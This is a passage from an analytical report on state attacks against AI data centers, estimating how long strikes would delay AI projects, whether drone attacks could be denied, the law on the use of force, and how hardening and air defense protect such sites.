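The maximal scenario is so much more effective because the attacker destroys 90 percent of the existing compute and then 90 percent of everything new, which holds the country at a tenth of its planned level. If planned compute doubles every 12 months, that is again a delay of 40 months, even if the factories keep delivering. But the attacker has to keep striking for that whole period, much as Ukraine had to keep striking the same refineries.

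The delay from a single strike should fall between the two extremes. Chip factories abroad would keep filling orders, but new chips need buildings with power and cooling. Sites already under construction could take some of them. Chips meant for a destroyed building might still sit in storage until the owner rebuilt it, and even a fast builder needs more than a year for a large site.

Funding is also uncertain. The model assumes that the victim keeps racing despite the attack and pays whatever it takes to stay on the original schedule, though its author acknowledges that investors and insurers would be wary of buildings that an enemy might bomb again. Construction in the Gulf has mostly continued since Iran's strikes, but those strikes damaged only three sites there, far less than 90 percent of anyone's computing. If private investors withdrew and the government didn't replace their money,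 recovery could take closer to 40 months than 11.

### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A government could also take the surviving chips from other users and give them to its leading AI project. In the model, the project receives nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute and of all later deliveries, and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike.

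For example, suppose a company has 20 percent of its country's compute. In the model, the leading company spends 37 percent of its compute on serving customers, which leaves research with 12.6 percent of the national total. A strike then destroys 90 percent of the country's chips, including the company's. The government gives the company control of nine-tenths of all surviving chips, so it now has 9 percent of the original national total, all of it for research. The leading project has lost less than a third of its compute, although the country has lost 90 percent.

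A smaller company that had only 10 percent of the national total before the strike would end up with more research compute afterward. In this model, a weak attack could therefore speed up the project it was meant to slow down.

The example understates the defender's difficulties in some ways. If an attacker hit the largest sites, the remaining chips would be scattered over many small ones, making them harder to use together for training. Chips also differ in type and age, and engineers would need time to move the work. The model also assumes that the government takes control in the same month as the strike, which seems very fast.

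Still, governments take computing capacity when they feel threatened. After far smaller attacks, Putin ordered Russian data centers to reserve a tenth of their capacity for essential services. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence, and had just seen its data centers bombed, would probably take much more.

### Better algorithms and automated research

Effective compute depends on algorithms as well as chips, so a project that has lost 90 percent of its chips can regain its former effective compute by making its algorithms ten times as efficient. That could take years at the ordinary pace of research, but it could be much quicker if AI systems did the research themselves.

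Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute during the first year after AI fully automates research inside a company. Spread evenly over the year, that is a tenfold gain every two months. At that rate, a company that lost 90% of its chips would need about two months to make up for the loss with better algorithms.

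This is probably too optimistic for the defender, because AIs doing research also need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. How much losing chips would slow them down is very uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models a race between a leading country and a follower, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. Under that assumption, an attacker would have to destroy three-quarters of a project's research compute to halve its pace. A project that lost 90 percent would still move at about a third of its former speed, so the tenfold gain would take about six months instead of two.

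The millionfold gain is one researcher's guess about something that has not happened, and Gan's square-root rule is an assumption. Strikes do more damage if progress depends more heavily on compute, and less if researchers can make most of their discoveries in small experiments.

Gan's equations were written to study agreements to pause AI development, but they can also give a rough estimate of the delay from a late strike. In the scenario, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed, and half of that progress comes in the last three months. If a strike destroys 90 percent of the leader's compute three months before the end, the remaining work takes about five months if chip deliveries continue on schedule and about ten if no new chips arrive. The strike therefore delays the leader by about two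 to seven months.

That is much less than the strike model's three-year limit. The two calculations cover somewhat different things. The strike model includes attacks on chip factories and repeated attacks on new data centers. It also requires the project to reach a fixed amount of effective compute, while in Gan's model the project keeps improving at a slower rate. But the size of the gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number. Both suggest that a determined project would eventually finish, and MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop progress.

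### A delay of months and a lead of months

A short delay could still matter if the race is close. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. A 3.5-month delay to the American leader would exceed that two-to-three-month gap. Such comparisons usually cover only released models, so the real gap could be wider.

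Catching up can also take longer than the size of the lead suggests. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped completely. At the start, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but fewer of these ideas remain as the gap closes. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months because it can do more of its own research.

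A state that bombs a leader it has been learning from would therefore slow itself down too. And a damaged leader would still make some progress, so the follower would probably need even longer to catch up than these figures suggest.

The delay needed also depends on the attacker's goal. A state that hopes to overtake its rival needs a delay longer than the time it takes to catch up. A state that wants to negotiate needs enough time for talks and inspections, which could easily take years. The model's author thinks that time gained by bombing would be hard to use for either purpose, because the victim would probably move its project into protected facilities under military control and have less reason to trust the attacker.

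All of this assumes that a lead in AI brings domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it does, even for the country that reaches AGI first. If they are right, being a few months late would be a setback rather than a disaster, and delaying a rival by a few months would not be worth a war. They also point out that merely believing a lead brings domination can give a state a reason to start a preventive war. A government that overestimated the stakes could therefore launch a strike that gained it very little.

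### Closing a site and stopping a project

All the calculations so far assume that the strike destroys the chips, and the strike model treats that loss as permanent. The drone attacks of 2026 mostly closed buildings, and it is much less clear how many chips they destroyed. Yandex says that its supercomputers survived the closure of the sites that housed them. If drones closed every data center in a country for six weeks without harming the chips inside, the country's AI projects would lose about six weeks.

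A news report that a data center is out of service is weak evidence of how long the project using it will be delayed. The project's owner might repair the site, move the machines or rent others. It still has its staff and code, and with a saved copy of the model it can resume training from a recent point once it has enough chips.

If Colossus 2's share of the compute that Epoch AI tracks is close to its 8 percent share of power capacity, and that compute doubles every 12 months, losing the whole site would set the total back by only about six weeks. But the owner might lose the only site where it could train its best model. The length of the project's delay would then depend on how quickly the owner could find a comparable cluster, which other companies would probably already be using.

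A strike on one site could stop one company for months but barely slow its country, unless that company is far ahead of its domestic competitors. If another American company were a month behind the leader, destroying the leader's cluster would delay the United States by about a month. The government could also help the damaged company by giving it a competitor's chips.

### The United States and China

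China would be more vulnerable than the United States to an exchange of strikes. The model puts China's share of the world's compute at 9 to 14 percent. If the United States had all the rest, a strike that destroyed 90 percent of American compute would leave it with roughly 9 percent of the pre-strike world total. Even such a successful attack would bring the United States down only to about China's level, and the United States would still have better access to new chips.

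China would also have to hit more data centers than the United States would, and its military is less able to operate far from home. The United States has bases and ships near China. The modeler considers a preemptive Chinese strike almost infeasible and an American one very difficult.

Attacking the supply chain would hardly help China. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips in American data centers, and its factories are so close to the Chinese coast that distance would not protect them as it protects data centers in Texas or Tennessee. But China also depends on Nvidia chips from the same factories, which it imports legally and illegally. Attacking the factories would slow both countries' AI industries, and an American counterattack could also hit China's own chip production.

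The country that is behind has the stronger motive to strike, but China, which has less compute, is also less able to carry out strikes. The United States is more able, but it has little reason to start a war to slow the race if it expects to win. It would have more reason if China pulled ahead, which is possible even with far fewer chips. Asia Society points out that the gap between the two countries' models shrank while the United States was tightening its export controls. A country's share of compute is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to the lead.

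Stealing an American model is one less violent option for China. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely do this if it wanted to, and that it could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Theft would also carry a much lower risk of war than a strike, and would give China the model instead of only delaying it.

A nuclear power with no significant AI industry might threaten both countries' projects to gain a say in what they do with AI. Neither country could respond by destroying its data centers, but both would be stronger opponents with many other ways to retaliate.

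### What drones could do across an ocean

China can't reach data centers in the American interior with drones launched from its own territory, so a drone attack on them would more likely resemble Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which took a year and a half to prepare. If American compute doubles every 12 months, it would grow to 2.8 times its original size in that time. Nearly two-thirds of the chips that an attacker needed to destroy would have arrived after planning began, many of them at sites that were unfinished or didn't exist when it began. Ukraine didn't have this problem, because Russia had stopped making the bombers it was targeting decades earlier.

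Spiderweb's results also suggest that such an attack would leave most of a country's compute intact. Ukraine caused confirmed losses at two of five bases. If an attacker targeted 40 sites that held all of a country's compute in equal shares, succeeded at the same rate, and destroyed every chip at the sites it hit, the country would lose 40 percent of its compute. Assuming that every chip is destroyed is extremely generous to the attacker. If chips kept arriving on a schedule that would have doubled the country's compute every 12 months without the attack, it would be back to its old level in less than six months and would reach a milestone at four times that level less than two months late.

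In the strike model, the longest delays come from attacking new data centers month after month, which an operation that relies on surprise can't do. A state could keep up such a campaign only with missiles, aircraft or ships, and it would then be in an open war with a nuclear power.

The US response to a smaller attack is less certain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems and infrastructure a significant gap. It proposes that the government commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. These measures would be a mild response to an attack that set dozens of data centers on fire, and no president would need a prepared strategy to respond more forcefully to that. They seem better suited to an attack on one or two sites.

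Drones alone could plausibly hit about one or two sites in the United States at most. Such an attack might interrupt a single project for weeks or months if the attacker knew which site mattered and the developer had no other cluster to use. That could be useful to a rival two or three months behind. But the rival would have to strike at the right moment, probably without knowing exactly how far the project had come, and accept some risk of nuclear war for a delay that might last only a few weeks.

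## Could a state hide its part in a drone strike on a data center?

A state that secretly struck a leading AI data center in peacetime might leave too little evidence to convince a court, but the government it attacked would probably still work out who was responsible. Very few states have both a reason to attack such a site and the means to do it.

No state is known to have tried to hide its part in a drone strike on a data center. The states that attacked data centers in 2026 were at war and mostly spoke openly about their attacks. The closest evidence on hidden drone operations comes from unexplained flights over European airports and military bases, most of which caused disruption rather than damage.

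### Four things an attacker can deny

Calling an attack deniable can mean several things:

- Who flew the drones. The pilots could be soldiers, intelligence officers or criminals who don't know who is paying them.
- Who ordered the attack. A government can admit that its own people took part and blame a commander who acted alone.
- What the attackers meant to hit. A government can admit the attack and say it was aiming at the factory next door.
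- Whether the victim can prove its case in public. An intelligence service may be certain because of an intercepted call and still keep quiet to protect its source.

Investigators could identify a drone correctly and still blame the wrong country for the attack. In August 2026, Lithuania's defense minister, Robertas Kaunas, confirmed a military intelligence warning that Russia might attack Baltic infrastructure with captured Ukrainian drones. *Russia may use captured Ukrainian drones to attack Baltic infrastructure* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) reports that the aim would be to create doubt about where the attack came from. Kaunas gave no details of targets or timing, and Moscow denies planning to attack NATO members.

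### Attacks that states acknowledged

Ukraine claimed Operation Spiderweb on the day it happened. Twelve days later, on June 13, 2025, Israel opened its war on Iran with air strikes and with drones that agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, launched from inside Iran. Israeli officials told reporters about the drones that same day, and Mossad released video.

Both countries needed secrecy until the first drone took off, but they had little reason to hide their role afterward, because success impressed their allies and worried their enemies. Israel's aircraft were also bombing Iran openly, so silence about the drones would have hidden very little. These operations show that a state can prepare an attack in secret, but they are poor evidence that it could deny one later, because neither country tried.

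Iran also spoke openly about hitting Amazon's data centers in March 2026, although it was vague about why. RUSI leaves open whether Iran's leaders or a more junior commander made the decision, and thinks the strategic effect is largely the same either way. Who decided would matter more in peacetime, when a government might try to avoid retaliation by blaming and punishing a subordinate.

At Sasovo, it was unclear at first whether the attackers had aimed at the Yandex data center or the machine-tool plant around it. The plant, Sasta, supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

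Ukraine could have left that doubt in place, since an arms supplier is much easier to defend as a military target than a search company's servers. But President Zelensky acknowledged the strike the same day, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). A day later he confirmed the strike on Kaluga and called it "our tit-for-tat response," as *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reported. He wanted Russia to understand the attacks as a reply, so Russia had to know who had made them and why.

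### Unexplained drones over Europe

*Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London, covers 144 reports of drones over European countries between August 2024 and February 2026. It leaves out cases the analysts attributed to hobbyists or to the war in Ukraine. Nearly half of the remaining reports came from military sites, about a quarter from ports, energy plants and other infrastructure, and 18 percent from civilian airports. The average rose from four reports a month to 22.5 a month between September and December 2025.

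They consider it highly likely that Russia ran a drone campaign, and likely that it used ships linked to Russia. They report that in February 2026 the Swedish military said a drone near the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* had come from a Russian spy ship, which contradicts their statement that no European government has publicly attributed a sighting to Russia. WTOP News' *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (2026) names Sweden as the only country to have blamed Moscow directly. President Putin said in May 2026 that Russia was not waging a sabotage campaign in Europe.

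In many of the other cases, investigators still don't know whether there was a drone. Copenhagen Airport closed for four hours on September 22, 2025. Nine months later, the city's police could neither confirm nor rule out that foreign drones had been there, according to Poulsen (2026), in *Endnu en politikreds melder om manglende dronebeviser*. The broadcaster TV 2 asked all twelve Danish police districts about the September sightings. None of the eight that had reached a conclusion could establish that anyone had flown illegal drones, B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reported. UA.News reported that Norwegian police closed their inquiry into a similar shutdown at Oslo on November 6, 2025, for lack of evidence. It also reported that an unidentified drone stopped traffic at Cologne/Bonn Airport for about two and a half hours on November 27.

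Some sightings were probably mistakes. Journalists at the Dutch outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 reports from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. On September 28, 2025, Danish soldiers fired at what they thought was a drone. The Danish military later admitted that an airliner might have been passing at the time, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*.

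Edwards and colleagues reply that Europe's detection equipment is so poor that many real drones would also go unconfirmed. This is a fair point, but it makes the unconfirmed reports weak evidence either way. The case for a campaign has to rest on better-documented incidents, such as one at the Danish port of Køge on January 3, 2025, when police confirmed up to 20 large drones flying in formation, though nobody has publicly established who flew them.

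Politics also slows attribution. German authorities recorded more than 1,000 suspicious drone sightings in 2025, and the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, blamed a state actor without formally naming Russia. A government that names an attacker has to explain how it will respond, so it may prefer not to name one even when it has a strong suspicion.

| Date | Incident | State of the attribution |
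|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2025 | Drones over the port of Køge | Police confirmed the drones; operator unknown |
| June 1, 2025 | Operation Spiderweb | Ukraine claimed it the same day |
| June 13, 2025 | Drone launches inside Iran | Israeli officials described them the same day |
| September 22, 2025 | Closure of Copenhagen Airport | Police cannot say whether there were drones |
| November 27, 2025 | Drone at Cologne/Bonn Airport | No operator identified at the time |
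| February 2026 | Drone near the *Charles de Gaulle* | Sweden blamed Russia |
| March 1, 2026 | Amazon data centers in the Gulf | Iran spoke openly of the attack; unclear who gave the order |
| From September 23, 2026 | Ukrainian data centers | Russia's defense ministry announced strikes |
| October 8, 2026 | Yandex, Sasovo | Zelensky acknowledged it the same day |
| October 9, 2026 | Yandex, Kaluga | Zelensky confirmed it the same day |

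A drone strike on a data center would be harder to hide than the recent drone flights over Europe. According to European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026), nobody shot down or intercepted any of the drones seen over air bases and airports, so investigators usually had nothing to examine. A strike would leave fragments and a burnt building, so investigators would know a drone had been there. The victim would also devote far more people and money to the investigation than Danish police could spend on reports of lights in the sky.

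A closer parallel may be an incident at Leipzig airport in early August 2026, when an unidentified small drone reportedly targeted a Ukrainian cargo plane. Antena 3's *Rusia pregătește drone ucrainene pentru un atac sub steag fals* mentioned it a day later without naming a suspect, but a day is far too short for an investigation.

Investigators often identify the state responsible eventually. The International Center for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague counts at least 151 hostile operations that Russia has planned or carried out in Europe since February 2022, and includes only cases it can attribute with confidence. Because attribution takes time, it often adds cases long after they happened, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Some of Russia's deniability was therefore temporary, but even temporary deniability could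 be valuable to a saboteur if the race it wants to influence is over within a year.

### What investigators could use

Investigators usually start with the wreckage. The parts and the explosive may show what kind of drone it was and where somebody bought the components. Knowing the model helps a lot if only one country builds it and much less if anyone can buy it.

Police can use purchases, rentals, phone records and border crossings to find the people who carried out a strike. An attack from close range leaves more of these traces than one from across a border, because somebody has to be in the country. But the people arrested may be able to say who flew the drone without knowing which government, if any, ordered the attack. Edwards and colleagues describe how Russian intelligence services now recruit petty criminals and others online, after European countries expelled many of their officers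 in 2022.

Using ships and companies can also make a state's part hard to prove. In September 2025 French commandos boarded the *Boracay*, a tanker that authorities suspected of a part in the drone flights over Denmark. They found two Russians on board who worked for a private security company founded by former intelligence officers. Edwards and colleagues see this as direct evidence that the ship had links to Russian intelligence, but no government has publicly tied any such ship to a particular flight over Denmark.

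Intercepted messages and informants provide the best evidence of who ordered a strike, but this is also the evidence a government least wants to publish, because the other side would find the source and shut it down. The government can show the evidence to allies in private, but voters and neutral countries have to trust its account.

Motive is the remaining clue, and it is unusually important here. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) argues that a government can come under suspicion because it wanted what happened, even if it left no direct evidence. Joseph and Malis think governments can reduce this suspicion with a cover story, an open action that offers another explanation for the result. For example, export controls might explain why a rival's AI project quietly fell behind, but no trade policy would explain drones crashing into a building.

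Misleading wreckage would have to be very persuasive to clear a suspect with a strong motive. For illustration, suppose investigators start with a 90 percent probability that the victim's main rival is responsible, or odds of 9 to 1. They then recover drones of a type that the other suspects are twice as likely to have used. The odds fall to 4.5 to 1, which is still a probability of 82 percent.

How strongly people suspected a rival state would depend on the scale and timing of the attack. If a few drones damaged one American data center, China would be an obvious suspect, but so would domestic extremists who oppose AI. Simultaneous attacks on many sites would point more strongly to a state, because almost no private group could carry them out. A strike just as a secret project reached an important stage could also narrow the list of suspects, because whoever ordered it probably had spies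 inside the project, and few governments could manage that.

With so few suspects, a false accusation is also a danger. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could attack an American site and expect Washington to blame Beijing. 82 percent may be enough for sanctions, but it is a frightening basis for attacking a nuclear power.

### The law on the use of force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defense or when the Security Council authorizes it. Burning down a foreign data center with drones would be a use of force under any ordinary reading of that rule. A state would be as responsible for the attack if it hired criminals to carry it out as if it sent soldiers.

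Fear of a rival's future AI would be a weak legal excuse for a strike. Lawyers who accept that a state may strike first generally require that the state face an imminent armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

If a strike did enough damage to count as an armed attack, the victim could respond with necessary and proportionate force. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. Fires at dozens of sites almost certainly would, but a fire in one empty building might not. The United States has long argued that any illegal use of force is enough.

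The rules on self-defense make it harder to justify using force against a hidden attacker. In 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved Iran fired the missile that hit a tanker. Force used in self-defense must also stop or prevent attacks rather than punish one that is over, so a military response becomes harder to justify the longer an investigation takes. The victim could still impose sanctions. But a government that believed its security was at stake might not wait for proof that would satisfy a court.

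### Secrecy against deterrence

A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a clear threat also makes a later attack much easier to attribute. Suppose China warned that it would sabotage any American company that let AI take over its research, and drones then hit a company that had just done so. Most people would blame China before seeing any forensic evidence. If China had said nothing, it could deny the attack more easily, but the company would have had no warning.

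Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence by denial works even if the saboteur stays anonymous. That requires the developer to expect sabotage that would stop the project. One drone attack probably wouldn't stop it. A long series might, but each attack would give investigators more wreckage and another chance to arrest somebody.

A government can also hide an operation from the public while the rival government knows who is behind it, as political scientist Austin Carson argues in his book *Secret Wars*. Soviet and American pilots fought each other in the Korean War, for example. Rival powers in such cases often knew about each other's secret activity and helped keep it quiet, according to a review in Lawfare. They feared escalation, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, because hawks at home might have pushed both governments toward a wider war if the public had found out.

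Even if the attacking and targeted governments both wanted to hide an attack that set a data center on fire, they might not be able to. After the attack on Sasovo, the news agency Interfax quoted Yandex's statement almost word for word but replaced the drone attack with "an incident," and the state agency RIA Novosti mentioned only a fire. These omissions did not hide the attack, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026), because another Russian outlet had printed the full statement, satellite maps showed the blaze, and customers had lost their services.

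States could more easily stay silent about attacks lower on the escalation ladder. If hackers spoiled a training run, perhaps only the developer and two intelligence services would ever know. Carson's argument therefore fits covert sabotage much better than it fits drone strikes.

### Can a hidden attack send a message?

Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue in *Covert Communication* that covert action can show resolve. They used declassified documents to study Soviet and American intervention in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War. Both rivals and local allies noticed the secret aid and judged from it how determined the sender was. These observers found the signal credible because the sender had spent resources it could not get back and had risked both escalation by the other side and political trouble at home.

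A drone strike on a data center would meet some of these conditions better than others. The drones are cheap, although preparing the operation is not, and an authoritarian government may have little to fear from its own public. But the risk of escalation would be enormous. A rival that identified the attacker would have little reason to doubt the attacker's willingness to take risks.

It is less clear what else the rival would conclude. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the theory persuasive overall but points out that secret action can also look like weakness, because it is usually cheaper and less risky than open action. By her count, the United States tried to change foreign regimes covertly 66 times during the Cold War and openly only six times. In most of the covert cases, it chose secrecy because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. A government whose data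 center burned might therefore conclude that the attacker was afraid to act openly and would back down if exposed.

O'Rourke also asks whether a secret operation can show that a state is ready to do anything beyond that operation. In the Cold War cases, secret operations seem to have mainly signaled that the state was willing to intervene secretly in that particular dispute. This is a serious problem for an escalation ladder, where each step is supposed to make the next one believable. A secret cyberattack shows that a state will carry out secret cyberattacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the state would bomb a data center.

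States hide operations for many other reasons too, so the target may not realize that one is meant as a message. In Angola and Afghanistan, rivals could watch the aid grow and draw conclusions over time. A single explosion would give the target much less to interpret, and because it would happen on the target's own soil, the target would have more reason to retaliate than to study the attacker's intentions.

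The attacker could explain itself through a private channel, but a government can back away from a private warning more easily than from a public one. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes how American officials publicized efforts to deter Russian election interference, because a government that backs away from a public threat loses credibility. Two nuclear powers might value the flexibility of a private warning in a crisis, but that flexibility also gives the rival less reason to believe the warning.

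A state also can't easily prove that it has a hidden capability without losing it. *International Security*'s *Conceal or Reveal?* describes the choice between revealing a secret weapon for political gain and concealing it so that it will work in a war. States are more likely to reveal a capability they could duplicate. Iran can show off its long-range drones because it can build more. A hidden team is useless once exposed, so a foreign state would have the most trouble making open threats with the drones that could reach the American interior.

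A state can make a threat privately, but that wouldn't protect it after a strike, because the victim's government would know whom to blame and could retaliate just as secretly. Secrecy would mainly spare the victim's government public pressure to respond at once. That could matter a good deal between nuclear powers, because it would give both governments time to stop.

Secrecy could also make the first strike more likely. Carson told E-International Relations that when rivals help keep each other's secrets, a government that is confident it won't be exposed may be more willing to intervene. With data centers, that confidence would probably be misplaced. A government that overestimated its ability to hide might attack a project it would otherwise have left alone, and then face the retaliation it had expected to avoid.

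## How well can hardening and air defense protect a data center?

Hardening and air defense can make a drone attack on a data center much less damaging, but some drones in a large attack will probably still get through. How well these defenses work depends on the weapon. A net that stops a small quadcopter won't stop a cruise missile. U.S. law also generally bars a data center's owner from shooting down drones above it.

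Until 2026, the industry planned mainly for intruders on the ground. Large sites have fences, vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost said that protection against missiles had not been the top priority.

### Nets, walls and bunkers

Passive protection does not depend on detecting or hitting the drone. Nets and metal screens, the cheapest kind, stand some distance from whatever they protect and are meant to catch a drone or set off its warhead early. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told *Scientific American* that overhead nets and screens can also make a site harder to survey from the air.

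Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens around its infrastructure. In a document that leaked earlier in 2026, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Rosneft was writing about oil facilities, which burn more easily than data centers, but computers are much more delicate than steel tanks.

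Blast protection means stronger walls and roofs, and barriers that keep an explosion in one part of a building from spreading to the next. The aim is to lose one hall instead of a whole building if a warhead goes off, which is realistic on a large campus. However, Oleksandr Olshansky, whose company MiroHost lost a data center in Kyiv to a Russian attack on September 23, said no fire suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. He thought only a site deep underground would be properly protected, and that building one was hardly realistic.

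Larry Hall, who owns the bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that an underground data center built to survive a nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as a new one above ground. Hall sells bunkers, so his figures may not be neutral, but they allow a rough estimate. If an AI campus has 4 million square feet of floor space and costs $30 billion, mostly for chips and other equipment, building it underground would add about $4 billion, or 13 percent. A developer in a race for superintelligence might pay that.

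Time could be the bigger obstacle to building underground. Hall estimates that an underground site takes more than three years to build, while the fastest builders finish large sites above ground in under two. A developer who built underground would therefore be sure to lose a year or more, to avoid an attack that might never come and might set it back only months. Underground sites are also harder to cool, maintain and expand.

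Burying a data center doesn't guarantee its safety either. Anton Averyanov, head of the Russian technology group ST IT, told Kommersant that underground sites would probably be safe from light drones, but that larger charges could break through the soil. In June 2025, American aircraft dropped their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant under a mountain. Few states have such weapons, so a deep site would still be out of reach for most attackers.

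### Russia's guidance to data center operators

After the October 2026 attacks on Yandex, Sberbank and VK, a task force under Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers against drones and other aerial threats. They cover planned, unfinished and working sites, regardless of who owns them. Kommersant reported that the task force divides the sites into three classes by the consequences of a successful attack.

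| Class | Consequence of serious damage | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1, strategic | Key government functions stop for an hour or more | Underground or in a bunker |
| K2, regional or industrial | Economically or socially important systems fail for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3, corporate | Individual organizations suffer large losses | Ordinary building above ground |

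The recommended measures include stronger structures, nets, jamming equipment, systems for stopping drones, and backup for critical services. The recommendations also call for operators to make existing sites harder to see from the air and to consider how far a site is from the border, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* adds that a central coordination center would connect operators with the emergency services, the police and the military. Some operators had already begun to put up nets.

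The classes measure how quickly an attack would disrupt public life. A training cluster could be the most valuable computing site in the country and still belong in K3, because no ministry or hospital would lose service if a training run stopped. A government that wanted to protect AI development would need another test, such as how long it would take to replace the site.

The document contains recommendations, but operators have a strong reason to follow them. The Record reports that a decree President Putin signed in late August allows the government to temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it adequately.

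Industry participants expect protective measures to raise the price of data center services by about 10 percent, not counting inflation, according to news reports. Roman Chustuzian of the investment company KAMA FLOW said that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of the site itself. He thought this was little compared with losing 87 percent of a site's value and months of operation, Kommersant reported.

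On Chustuzian's figures, the protection pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss over the life of the site by about 6 to 11 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible near Moscow, where drones have already closed several sites. The spending is much harder to justify to shareholders for a data center in Tennessee. But the required reduction could be smaller for an AI campus, because the cost of nets and walls depends on the size of the buildings, while most of the money goes into the chips inside them.

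Neither estimate seems to include a bunker for every strategic site, which would cost far more. Additional facilities can also take 6 to 12 months to build, according to Kommersant.

### Finding a drone and stopping it

Every active defense depends on detection. Radar, cameras, microphones and radio sensors can all help find a drone, but each misses some drones, so most sites would need several kinds. Even a few minutes' warning can save lives, though detection can't stop a drone by itself. MiroHost's staff were in a shelter elsewhere when their data center was hit.

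Jamming blocks the radio signals a drone uses to communicate or navigate. It works best against a drone that needs a live connection to its pilot. Stokel-Walker notes that some newer drones give off no control signals, and the SBU said some of its Spiderweb drones kept flying without a signal. Greater autonomy therefore makes jamming less useful. Jamming can also disrupt nearby phones, aircraft and emergency radios, which is one reason governments restrict it.

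Guns are cheap to fire but protect only a small area, and the drones they hit fall on the ground below. Interceptor drones chase attacking drones and ram them or explode beside them. Ukraine has used them in large numbers against Russia's long-range drones. The San Francisco start-up Impact Drones wants to sell them to data centers, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). The company plans to keep them in sealed containers on site and launch them automatically, with one model for slow, low-flying drones and a jet-powered one for faster targets. In August it was still preparing its first trial deliveries, so these plans are not evidence of performance.

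Air defense missiles reach much farther and can stop cruise missiles. Some types can also stop ballistic missiles. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the state outlet Vesti that private owners might eventually use jammers and anti-drone guns, but only proper air defense would help against missiles.

The table gives a rough judgment of what each layer can do.

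| Layer | Small drones launched nearby | Long-range one-way attack drones | Heavy missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and screens | Useful | Some reduction in damage | Almost none |
| Blast protection | Useful | Keeps the damage to a smaller area | Limited |
| Underground construction | Very strong | Strong if deep enough | Varies with depth and weapon |
| Detection | Very short warning | Longer warning | Short warning |
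| Jamming | Strong against piloted drones | Mixed | Very little |
| Guns | Useful at close range | Useful at close range | Very little |
| Interceptor drones | Useful if already on site | Strong | Almost none |
| Air defense missiles | Poor match, too few and too expensive | Strong but expensive | The main active defense |

Data centers in the Gulf face small drones, long-range drones and missiles. Large American sites are out of range of a rival's long-range drones, so their owners have to worry mainly about small drones launched nearby and, in an open war, missiles. Protection against small drones costs the least, but it has to be in place before the attack.

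### When stopping 90 percent is not enough

Suppose 20 drones attack a site and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, two get through. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 88 percent.

| Chance of stopping each drone | Average number getting through, out of 20 | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
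|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 1 | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% | 63% |

To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 20 drones, the defenders would need about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one. Few defenses are likely to sustain that rate night after night.

Several layers of defense can stop more drones than one. If guns stop 90 percent of the drones and interceptor drones stop 90 percent of the rest, only 1 percent get through. But this calculation assumes that the second layer works as well against the drones that the first one missed. If both layers rely on the same radar, a drone that the radar misses gets past both.

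In a real attack, the drones' chances of getting through are also linked. Suppose a defense stops every drone nine nights out of ten and none on the tenth, perhaps because the radar is being repaired. Against attacks of 20 drones, it lets through an average of two, the same as a defense that stops each drone independently with 90 percent probability. But it has a 90 percent chance of letting none through and a 10 percent chance of letting through all 20. An owner can't tell which of these defenses it has from an interception rate averaged over many attacks.

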